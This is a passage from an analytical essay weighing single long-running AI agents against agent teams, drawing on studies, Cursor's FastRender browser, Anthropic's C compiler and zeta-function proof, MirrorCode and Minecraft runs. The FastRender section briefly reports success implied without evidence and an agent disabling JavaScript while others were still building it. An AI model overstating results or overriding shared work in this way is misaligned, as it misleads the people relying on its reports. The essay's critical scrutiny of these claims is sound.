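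GPT-4o mini is far weaker than current models, and a stronger model might be better at delegating. The closest evidence against this is from Tran and Kiela, who tested a series of Gemini versions on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, newer versions did better both alone and as a sequential team, but the single model usually stayed slightly ahead.

### Parallel and sequential tasks

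These comparisons mostly use questions with short answers, and few of them involve tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, tested agents that had to search, edit files and run commands. It compared a lone agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews it. In a decentralised team, agents of equal rank discuss the task in rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange messages.

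The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, team and task set. This table shows relative changes, so the 80.8 percent rise on financial analysis means the success rate went from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

| Kind of task | One agent's success rate | Best team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
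| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent, but results varied enormously, for reasons visible in the run logs. To analyse a merger, one agent in a centralised team studied the news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations. None of them needed the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to study the same subjects one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

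In Minecraft, a lone agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the third agent could have done the task alone. The other two added messages that every agent then had to process.

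Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, but they matched only the maximum number of steps. Independent teams used 1.6 times as many tokens as lone agents, centralised teams almost 4 times as many and hybrid teams 6.2 times as many. The gain in financial analysis was therefore not measured with equal tokens, and a lone agent with four times the tokens might have closed some of the gap. The losses in Minecraft are more convincing, because extra tokens can't explain why a team does worse.

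The paper also offers a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks, but its own data include large exceptions. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 percent working alone and 79 percent in centralised teams. On command-line tasks, a lone agent scored well below the threshold, and teams still brought almost no improvement.

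The formula behind the rule explains 37.3 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full formula picks the best structure for 87 percent of the held-out combinations, but these come from the same six sets of tasks used to fit it. For a new task, whether its parts depend on each other is probably a better guide than the 45 percent threshold.

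### Bigger gains with bigger budgets

The most widely quoted result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's account of its research system. On an internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2 percent. Sonnet 4 is the weaker model, so a better model can't be the reason. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the lone agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

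Anthropic gives no token counts for the two sides of this test. Its general figures are 15 times as many tokens as a chat for a team and 4 times as many for a single agent, which suggest that the team used nearly four times as many as the lone agent. The company says teams do well mainly because they put enough tokens into a problem. In an analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95 percent.

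These figures don't show that tokens account for 80 percent of the 90.2 percent gain, because they come from different tests and the 80 percent figure is a correlation. Still, much of the gain probably came from using more tokens. The missing comparison is with a single agent that has the team's full token budget, keeps notes, and restarts with an empty context window whenever the old one fills up. Such an agent might eventually have found all the board members. The team would still have been faster, since Anthropic reports that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions.

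OpenAI tried a much larger team in October 2026, in a joint project with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research that it announced in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. The agents studied data on how millions of mouse brain cells respond when researchers disrupt particular genes. Each agent took one genetic change, examined how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. The researchers then combined the findings into a "reasoning atlas" that connects genes, cell responses and published work.

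EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the team of 1,946 agents, running on OpenAI's life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind, analyzed the mouse-brain data in 32 minutes. One lead was that disrupting Dctn1, a gene linked to a rare disease with Parkinson-like symptoms, increased the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research on faults in cholesterol transport. Another lead concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, which work together. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that in some neurons of the cerebellum, disrupting Tsc2 changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between neurons, but disrupting Tsc1 did not have the same effect. Nobody has yet confirmed either explanation in the laboratory.

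The researchers also compared the team with a single agent. On the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. Biologists read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. They preferred the team's report in 45 of 60 judgements and the single agent's in 10, with 5 ties. They rated novelty, support from evidence, priority for further research, and confidence, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*. These ratings don't establish that an explanation is true, and the 60 judgements aren't independent because they cover only 20 pairs. But a preference this strong is unlikely to be chance.

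The news accounts don't give token counts or costs for either side, so it is unclear whether the budgets were equal. If all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes, they ran for a total of about 1,040 hours, which would take one agent 43 days. An agent that had searched for anywhere near that long would probably have cited more than 11 sources.

A better control would be a short script that gives one agent one gene at a time and clears its context window in between. The reports on individual genes don't depend on each other, so the script should produce reports of about the same quality, only much later. By METR's rule for measuring tasks, this is one short task done nearly two thousand times. The team's clearest contribution was speed. (The researchers' estimate that a person would need months to a year for the same work is a projection from assumed reading times. They didn't time anyone.)

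### When a team has an advantage

Separable work explains the biggest gains, but a single agent can do the same work in sequence, given more time. The case for a team is stronger when the material does not fit into one context window. If ten subagents each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and return a 2,000-token summary, the lead agent can draw on 1.5 million tokens of material while reading only 20,000. A single agent can do the same by taking notes, but notes lose details just as summaries do, so it no longer has the advantage of avoiding information loss. Context windows have grown from the 200,000 tokens of Anthropic's 2025 system to a million, and some jobs that needed a team then now fit into one agent's window.

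Checking the work also matters. In the study by Kim and colleagues, independent teams, in which nobody compared the answers, did worst on five of the six sets of tasks. It seems that combining several unchecked answers can be worse than relying on one. An orchestrator helps by reviewing the work, but review by the same model is a weaker check than a test suite, which a lone agent can also use.

Different agents can also succeed on different problems. In their analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Tran and Kiela found 124 that only the single model answered correctly, 72 that only the sequential team did, and 265 that both did. At least one of them was right on 39.2 percent of the questions, compared with 33.1 percent for the single model. A judge that always recognized the correct answer could have captured that gain. Part of the gain is the benefit of a second try, though,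 because two attempts by the single model would also have differed on some questions.

Agents that run on different models should be less likely to make the same mistakes. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* includes a small trial of an automatically designed team that combines GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed team beat the best workflow built on either model alone on only two of the six test sets, and by less than half a point. On one set of programming problems, it did worse than workflows built on either model. The researchers note that the automatic design was not well optimised, and they expect a good mixed team to save money by leaving simple steps to a small model. That saving would be a reason to use a team even if it can't solve anything new.

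### How coordination fails

Most research on why teams fail builds on Cemri and colleagues' 2025 paper *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which identifies 14 kinds of failure. Kim and colleagues use it to sort errors into three groups: bad specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. The other studies include examples of all three.

Early versions of Anthropic's system had other specification problems besides the vague instructions about the semiconductor shortage. The lead agent sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple question, and agents kept searching for sources that didn't exist.

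Misalignment is the only one of the three that requires a team. Anthropic's agents distracted each other with too many updates. Its lead agent also couldn't redirect subagents while they worked and had to wait for every one in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Cursor's agents of equal rank also had misalignment problems, which led Cursor to separate planners from workers. Adding more agents can make these problems worse. In its review of earlier research, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists redundant outputs, too little diversity and rising coordination costs as explanations for why bigger teams stop improving.

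Verification fails when a team has the right answer but doesn't use it. Tran and Kiela's sequential team considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single model, and it often drifted from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single model made the same mistake on 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

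Kim and colleagues report that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run, not how many more tasks the teams get wrong. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the lone agent's. After the researchers accounted for their other measurements, the amplification figure had no detectable relationship with success.

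Anthropic reduced the overuse of resources by writing rules for team size into the lead agent's instructions. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research gets more than 10 subagents.

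## What have long runs and agent teams built in software?

Cursor's engineers ran into the same coordination problems on a much larger scale when they set hundreds of agents to work on one program. Their biggest test was building a web browser called FastRender. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for it in close to a week. Programmers who tried to run the result disagreed sharply about what Cursor had achieved.

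### Why Cursor gave up on equal agents

Lin's first design had no manager. The agents shared a file that listed the tasks, and each agent used it to claim a task and record its progress. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Lin made each agent lock the file before changing it, so the others had to wait until it released the lock. Agents held locks for too long or did not release them, and some failed while holding one. Others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three.

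Lin then dropped the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, but its edit would fail if another agent had changed the file in the meantime. This was simpler and broke less often, but the agents now avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent carried a feature through from start to finish, so the code kept changing without much progress.

The design that worked gave the agents separate roles. Planners explore the code and write tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task, finishes it and submits its changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Lin also tried an "integrator" agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it held up more work than it saved. He found that the wording of the prompts mattered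 more than the harness or the model.

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) reports from an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. Their changes rarely conflicted because the planners had given the workers separate parts of the browser. Lin let agents submit code with small errors, since insisting on perfect code would have kept other agents waiting. He said the errors were soon fixed and did not accumulate.

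### Did the browser work?

Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer tried to compile the published code (translate it into a form the computer can run), but the attempt stopped with 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) adds that none of the 100 most recent versions compiled cleanly and suspects that the browser had never worked.

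The 100 versions are weaker evidence than they seem. Lin put the peak rate at thousands of new versions an hour, so 100 could cover just a few minutes. Even at the project's average rate, nearly 30,000 versions in about three weeks, they would cover less than two hours. But the test shows that Cursor published the code without first getting it to compile.

Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser. Willison followed them and got a working window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible, but a closing quotation mark that should have appeared once appeared several times. JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

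People also disputed how much of the browser was original. Cursor had described it as built from scratch, but the agents copied in and modified Taffy, an existing library that handles two common kinds of page layout. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing a new one. Lin told Willison that he had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. Willison took the odd display faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

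The code itself seems poor. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5 percent of the systems the company sees. The company sells this kind of analysis, and it acknowledges that Cursor presented the browser as an experiment. It also estimates that the browser has over 3 million lines of code, equivalent to about 110 years of work by one person. That comparison is a poor measure of what the agents achieved if much of the code is unnecessary.

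Willison's (2026) *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* reports that the developer embedding-shapes later built a browser in three days with a single agent. It displays ordinary web pages with about 20,000 lines of Rust, the programming language FastRender also used, and no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to handle images and text. FastRender was more ambitious, and Willison had thought it was the first real example of thousands of agents doing something that couldn't be done another way. But after seeing the smaller browser, he wrote in a forum reply that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile.

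FastRender passes the attempts test on length alone. At roughly ten tokens a line, its million lines come to 10 million tokens, or about 80 responses of the maximum length that current Claude models can write. As with the million-token book, whether the parts fit together matters more than length, and the legible pages FastRender produced suggest that many of them did. Cursor didn't compare the team with a single agent at equal cost. The smaller browser, built by one agent, makes it doubtful that the team was good value, though a person guided that agent for three days.

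On the source test, people outside the run deserve much of the credit. Nobody could steer the agents once they had started, but the agents had the official web standards on disk and could compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. The strict Rust compiler also caught many errors. polyglotfacto, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, argued on a forum that unsupervised AI can't write a browser engine and that an expert in web standards has to design it. *Introducing Kitesurf*, from the internet company Cloudflare, describes a similar experience with a later browser. An early version worked badly until the engineers gave the AI a solid plan and a clear definition of success. To turn it into a usable product, they relied on Web Platform Tests, a large existing collection of browser tests.

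Cursor's other experiments were less striking but closer to ordinary work. Over more than three weeks, agents converted part of Cursor's product from one programming framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the early automated checks but needed careful review. In another experiment, a long-running agent made the company's video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code into an upcoming product.

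### A compiler that 16 agents wrote

Equal agents did much better in a project at Anthropic a few weeks later. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The agents had no orchestrator and could not message each other. Each ran in a version of the Ralph loop and picked whatever task seemed most obvious. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

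Giving each task its own lock may explain part of the difference from Cursor's first design, because one agent's claim didn't block the rest. The tests also divided the work, since there were hundreds and each agent could pick a different failing one. Opus 4.6 was also newer than any model Cursor had used, which may have helped.

The arrangement broke down when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system. This was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, a well-established C compiler:

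1. A test program compiled a random selection of Linux's files with GCC, enough to cover most of them, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly.
3. If it failed, the program compiled some of those files with GCC as well, to narrow down where the fault was.

The agents could then look for different faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those took another round of tests.

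The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build a working Linux for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used no outside code beyond Rust's standard library. But the compiler still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with all its optimisations off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but mostly failed.

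Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that AI now automates writing code, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

The compiler is stronger evidence than the browser on the attempts test. Its code would fit in only about eight maximum-length responses, but a model that wrote all eight without running anything would almost certainly leave a fault that stopped Linux from starting. The agents succeeded because they could find and repair such faults, as in the 50-stage problem.

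The work may not have needed a team. Nobody has tried it, but one agent in the same loop, with the same tests, might have finished in about 32 weeks, or sooner if the 16 agents lost much time to conflicting changes.

Carlini contributed a lot himself. He says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and he wrote new tests whenever he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. The result also depended on the model. When he gave earlier Claude models the same project, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

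Anthropic reported a bigger project in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model acted as the orchestrator, coordinating more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, windows, a login screen and an installer, which makes it a much more varied product than a compiler. The newspaper doesn't give the cost or explain how much of the design came from the engineer, so the cost and source tests can't yet be applied.

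### How far one agent gets

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, comes closer to showing what a long run can do without a team. One agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its code. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for whole programming languages. The agent has the program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original as often as it likes. Epoch AI's simple harness, which uses compaction, lets the agent edit files, run commands and check its work against the example tests. A task is solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, and on average about a third of the tests are hidden.

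Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of tools with about 16,000 lines of code for studying evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The longest run Epoch AI describes lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives these scores from June 2026:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
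|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% |

For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run produced a perfect solution, according to the researchers' paper, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. Four more programs had a run that passed over 99 percent of the tests. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 would probably score higher.

The accounts differ on the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, while Clark quotes the researchers as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The difference may come from different standards for success. The best versions of gotree, for example, failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't strictly count as solutions, but Epoch AI still describes gotree as rebuilt.

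Large budgets clearly matter. Many programming benchmarks allow between $1 and $10 per task, and a $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run after 4 percent of its spending. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, ten times the token limit in its paper for all but the largest programs. But the leaderboard leaves out the small programs, so comparing its scores with the paper's doesn't show the effect of the extra tokens.

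Newer models account for much of the progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. Better results sometimes cost less. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, though GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5.

Judged by the attempts test, a long run probably adds the most on the larger programs. A model might write one of the small utilities correctly in a single answer, but Gotree has more than 40 commands, and the only way to be sure what each one prints in unusual cases is to run it. A model can't get that information from single answers, however many it gives, unless it remembers the original's code from training.

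The models may well remember some of the code, since the programs are all open source. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that the models had memorised. Memory therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have contributed. It may also have helped with the C compiler, because the code of GCC and other C compilers is easy to find online.

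In MirrorCode, a single agent kept making progress for days, which weakens the case that big programs need teams. The source test is also unusually clear here, because people had already designed the program, written its documentation and produced a working copy to check against. The agent started with much more than an engineer who has to find out what a customer wants.

### Four agents in Minecraft

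A game gives agents feedback but no ready-made design to follow. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. To reach the dragon, players have to gather materials, make tools, collect rare items in a second dimension and find an underground portal to a third. The agents played by writing short programs, such as one to walk to a spot and mine nearby iron, and reading the text that came back. They talked through the game's chat and kept shared notes. Nobody assigned roles or intervened during the run.

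The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. At the model's introductory price, the four players' tokens cost about $520. The dragon fight took half of the run, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that ten crystals kept restoring the dragon's health. The agents could reach the crystals by stacking dirt beside the pillars that held them. Destroying all ten took nearly five hours, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. The crystals are a standard part of the fight, so the agents were recovering from a bad plan rather than inventing a new strategy.

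To win with a single answer, the model would have to write one program in advance that could win in a world it had never seen. That seems very unlikely, because 22 percent of the agents' programs ended in an error. If winning took only 50 programs, run one after another, and each had a 78 percent chance of running cleanly, the chance of all 50 running cleanly would be about four in a million. The run therefore very probably passes the attempts test, and the gain comes from seeing the result of each program before writing the next.

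Faldor and colleagues report only one run and no comparison with a lone agent. They cite a hobby project from the month before in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon at a harder difficulty setting. That agent had 37 high-level Minecraft tools, while the Gemini agents had only a general library for controlling a player. One agent can therefore finish the game with more help, but nobody has shown whether a lone Gemini agent could finish it without those tools.

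The team did have some advantages over a lone player. In the opening hours, one agent looked for food while others mined diamonds, smelted iron and prepared the portal to the second dimension. Later, an agent drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the final portal. A teammate eight metres away picked them up two and a half minutes before the game would have deleted them. A lone player would have had to return to the spot in time.

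Teams did worse than one agent in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tests, but those tests were short crafting tasks. The full game has many tasks in different places that players can do at the same time.

The agents also had help that a human player doesn't get. Their programs could detect blocks behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state, and a ready-made tool planned their routes. The model already knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and they also acknowledge that one success isn't enough to tell how often the team would win.

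### What a newer model adds

None of these projects shows how much the workflow adds when the model stays the same. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gives an idea of how much a newer model can add. In December 2026 the institute reported results for three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released between the two, succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish.

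The newest model was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the models had similar harnesses and budgets, nearly all of the difference comes from the models. Long runs were still necessary, since even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took more than five hours. But the chance to run for a long time was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol.

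## What have long runs and agent teams found in mathematics and laboratory science?

Programming agents can test their code by running it. Agents working on an unsolved problem in mathematics have no known answer to check against, and a wrong proof can look much like a right one. Agents have still found important new results, and for one result Anthropic has published enough of the record for readers to follow the idea from agent to agent.

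The result is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the nontrivial zeros, the ones that matter for this purpose, all lie on a single line called the critical line. Until November 2026 nobody had a verified proof of this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians tried to prove it for as large a share of the zeros as they could. Before August the largest proven share was 5/12, about 41.7 percent.

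### Sixty subagents and the zeta function

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude broke the record. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. For the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs and refereed each other's work. They proved that more than 67 percent of the zeros lie on the line, though they didn't prove the hypothesis itself. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total.

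Anthropic sorts the subagents into five roles. A longer history that Claude compiled from the logs, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, shows that some of these groups contributed less to the result than the summary suggests:

| Role in Anthropic's summary | Agents | Detail from the history |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 | One reached one half, the other two thirds |
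| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 | Six were useful to the paper; seven produced other results or tools |
| Tried to develop new ideas and failed | 30 | Two of these never ran |
| Checked arguments | 13 | Eight checked this result; five checked other claims |
| Helped with the paper | 2 | One wrote it; one read the literature |

According to the history, the agents spent about 21 hours on the hypothesis and related problems, with almost entirely negative results, and the new theorem grew out of one of the failures. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* says instead that the model quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to an easier question.

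### From a failed attempt to two thirds

That failure came from an agent labelled R4, which tried to construct a mathematical object whose existence would prove the hypothesis. It got stuck because an operator it had built from the primes had dozens of negative eigenvalues, and a proof needed none. (Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise how an operator or matrix acts.) The orchestrator did nothing with this result for twelve hours, then gave a new subagent, E2, a possible way to use it. In a related matrix, each pair of zeros off the line should produce one negative eigenvalue, so an upper limit on the number of negative eigenvalues would also limit the number of zeros off the line.

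E2 worked alone for 3 hours and 34 minutes, according to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026). It soon concluded that the idea was useless, because the correctly defined matrix had no negative eigenvalues anywhere it could compute. It then counted the positive ones instead. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and each pair of zeros off the line adds one positive and one negative.

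In a stretch with 100 zeros, ignoring repeated ones, the primes alone show that the matrix has at least 75 positive eigenvalues. If *k* pairs lie off the line, then 100 − 2*k* zeros lie on it, and the matrix has at most (100 − 2*k*) + *k* = 100 − *k* positive eigenvalues. So *k* is at most 25, and at least 50 of the 100 zeros lie on the line.

The next morning, Sumner wrote "Push it to 2/3", a target the orchestrator had already suggested. The orchestrator asked one subagent to look for better test functions (the functions used to build the matrix) and another, E2-pairs, to reduce the argument's loss from pairs off the line.

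Both improvements can be expressed with one number, *c*, which depends on the test functions. For *N* zeros, with suitable scaling, the eigenvalues add up to about *N* and their squares add up to about *cN*.

| Argument | Share of zeros on the line | With *c* = 4/3 | With better test functions, *c* = 1.3275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | at least 2/*c* − 1 | 50% | 50.66% |
| E2-pairs | at least 2 − *c* | 66.7% | 67.25% |

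The second formula follows from the fact that (μ − 1)² can't be negative for any eigenvalue μ, so μ² is at least 2μ − 1. Summing over *n* eigenvalues gives *cN* ≥ 2*N* − *n*, so *n* is at least (2 − *c*)*N*. The orchestrator had mentioned this inequality in E2-pairs' brief only to dismiss it. Applied to all the positive eigenvalues, it gives 67 in every 100, which is worse than the 75 that E2 already had. Although the brief favoured another method, E2-pairs proved that the bound holds for the zeros on the line alone, where 67 is much better than 50.

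The result was nearly lost when an infrastructure error stopped the run four minutes after E2-pairs saved its proof to disk. The orchestrator found the file, checked the five-line proof and restarted the subagent, which took another eleven minutes to apply the inequality to the zeros.

### Was it the team?

Both sessions used teams of agents, so the second session's success doesn't show that many agents do better than one. The first session ran about 1,000 short-lived agents, which proposed ideas and attacked each other's, and it left a file of 106 ideas that had survived its own tests. The second succeeded with 60 subagents after 650 ideas had failed. If anything, the comparison is between many brief attempts and fewer long ones, in which later agents could read what earlier ones had found.

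The orchestrator also began the second session with a list of failures to avoid, and Sumner kept asking for new directions and set the two-thirds target. According to the history, neither key argument used anything from the first session, but the logs can't rule out that reading the old file prompted the orchestrator's idea. Anthropic gives only a combined token total for the two sessions, so we can't tell whether the second used more. Each session happened only once, so the difference in results could also be luck.

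The two decisive steps look more like long reasoning than teamwork. E2 and E2-pairs each received a written brief and some files but could not see the other agents' conversations. E2 wrote almost nothing for about 37 minutes, then wrote out its whole argument for one half. E2-pairs read its files and then wrote nothing for 91 minutes. An hour of numerical experiments did help E2-pairs by showing that a premise of its brief was wrong. The team's main contribution to both agents was a good question and reports on what had already failed.

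One could test this by giving the same model E2's brief and files a few hundred times, with no tools, and checking whether any answer contains the argument that counts positive eigenvalues. The 31 million tokens would cover about 240 answers of the maximum length that current Claude models allow. If the argument appeared, the model could have taken that step in a single answer, and the team's main contribution would be finding the question. If it never appeared, the case for the long run would be stronger, though 240 failures would still be consistent with a success rate of about 1 percent.

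During the run, numerical experiments and other copies of Claude checked the work. Three referees examined E2's argument without seeing each other's reports. One found a gap and proposed a repair, which a fourth made rigorous. Two referees reviewed the next step. One put the chance that two thirds was right at 93 percent, provided the groundwork for the one-half result was sound. The other did not assume the groundwork was sound and put the overall chance at about 40 percent. The orchestrator concluded that a person should read the final draft next.

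Alpöge and Furman (2026), mathematicians at Anthropic, verified Claude's proof and accepted responsibility for it in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined it at short notice. In September, Lamzouri (2026) reached the same 67.25 percent with a simpler proof in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*. He calls Claude's argument technically intricate and says its main mechanism is hard to see at first. According to Centrum.cz (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard valued the new ideas in Claude's proof more than the percentage.

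The proof also relies heavily on earlier human work. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery had obtained the two-thirds figure for zeros that don't repeat by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. A recent series of papers had shown how to use his techniques without that assumption, and Claude combined them with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

### Three days on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, announced its proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on 6 November 2026. The conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s, implies that quantum computers have no huge advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data, if speed means how often the computer has to read the data. The reasoning goes as follows:

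1. If a quantum algorithm reads its data *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the data, of degree at most 2*T*.
2. The conjecture states that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence on its value.
3. An ordinary computer can find that bit, read it, and repeat the process with the simpler polynomial that remains.
4. When no influential bit is left, the answer hardly depends on the rest of the data, so the computer can stop.

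For most inputs, this takes only polynomially more reads than the quantum algorithm needs. PSI proved that a polynomial of degree *d* has a bit whose influence is at least about 1/*d*⁶.

According to PSI's announcement, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 480*, the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run. PSI then set it to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice along the way. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company ran several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model on its own research harness, but gives no number. AI models wrote the formal statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean version. David Turturean of PSI built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s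 pomocí AI* (2026).

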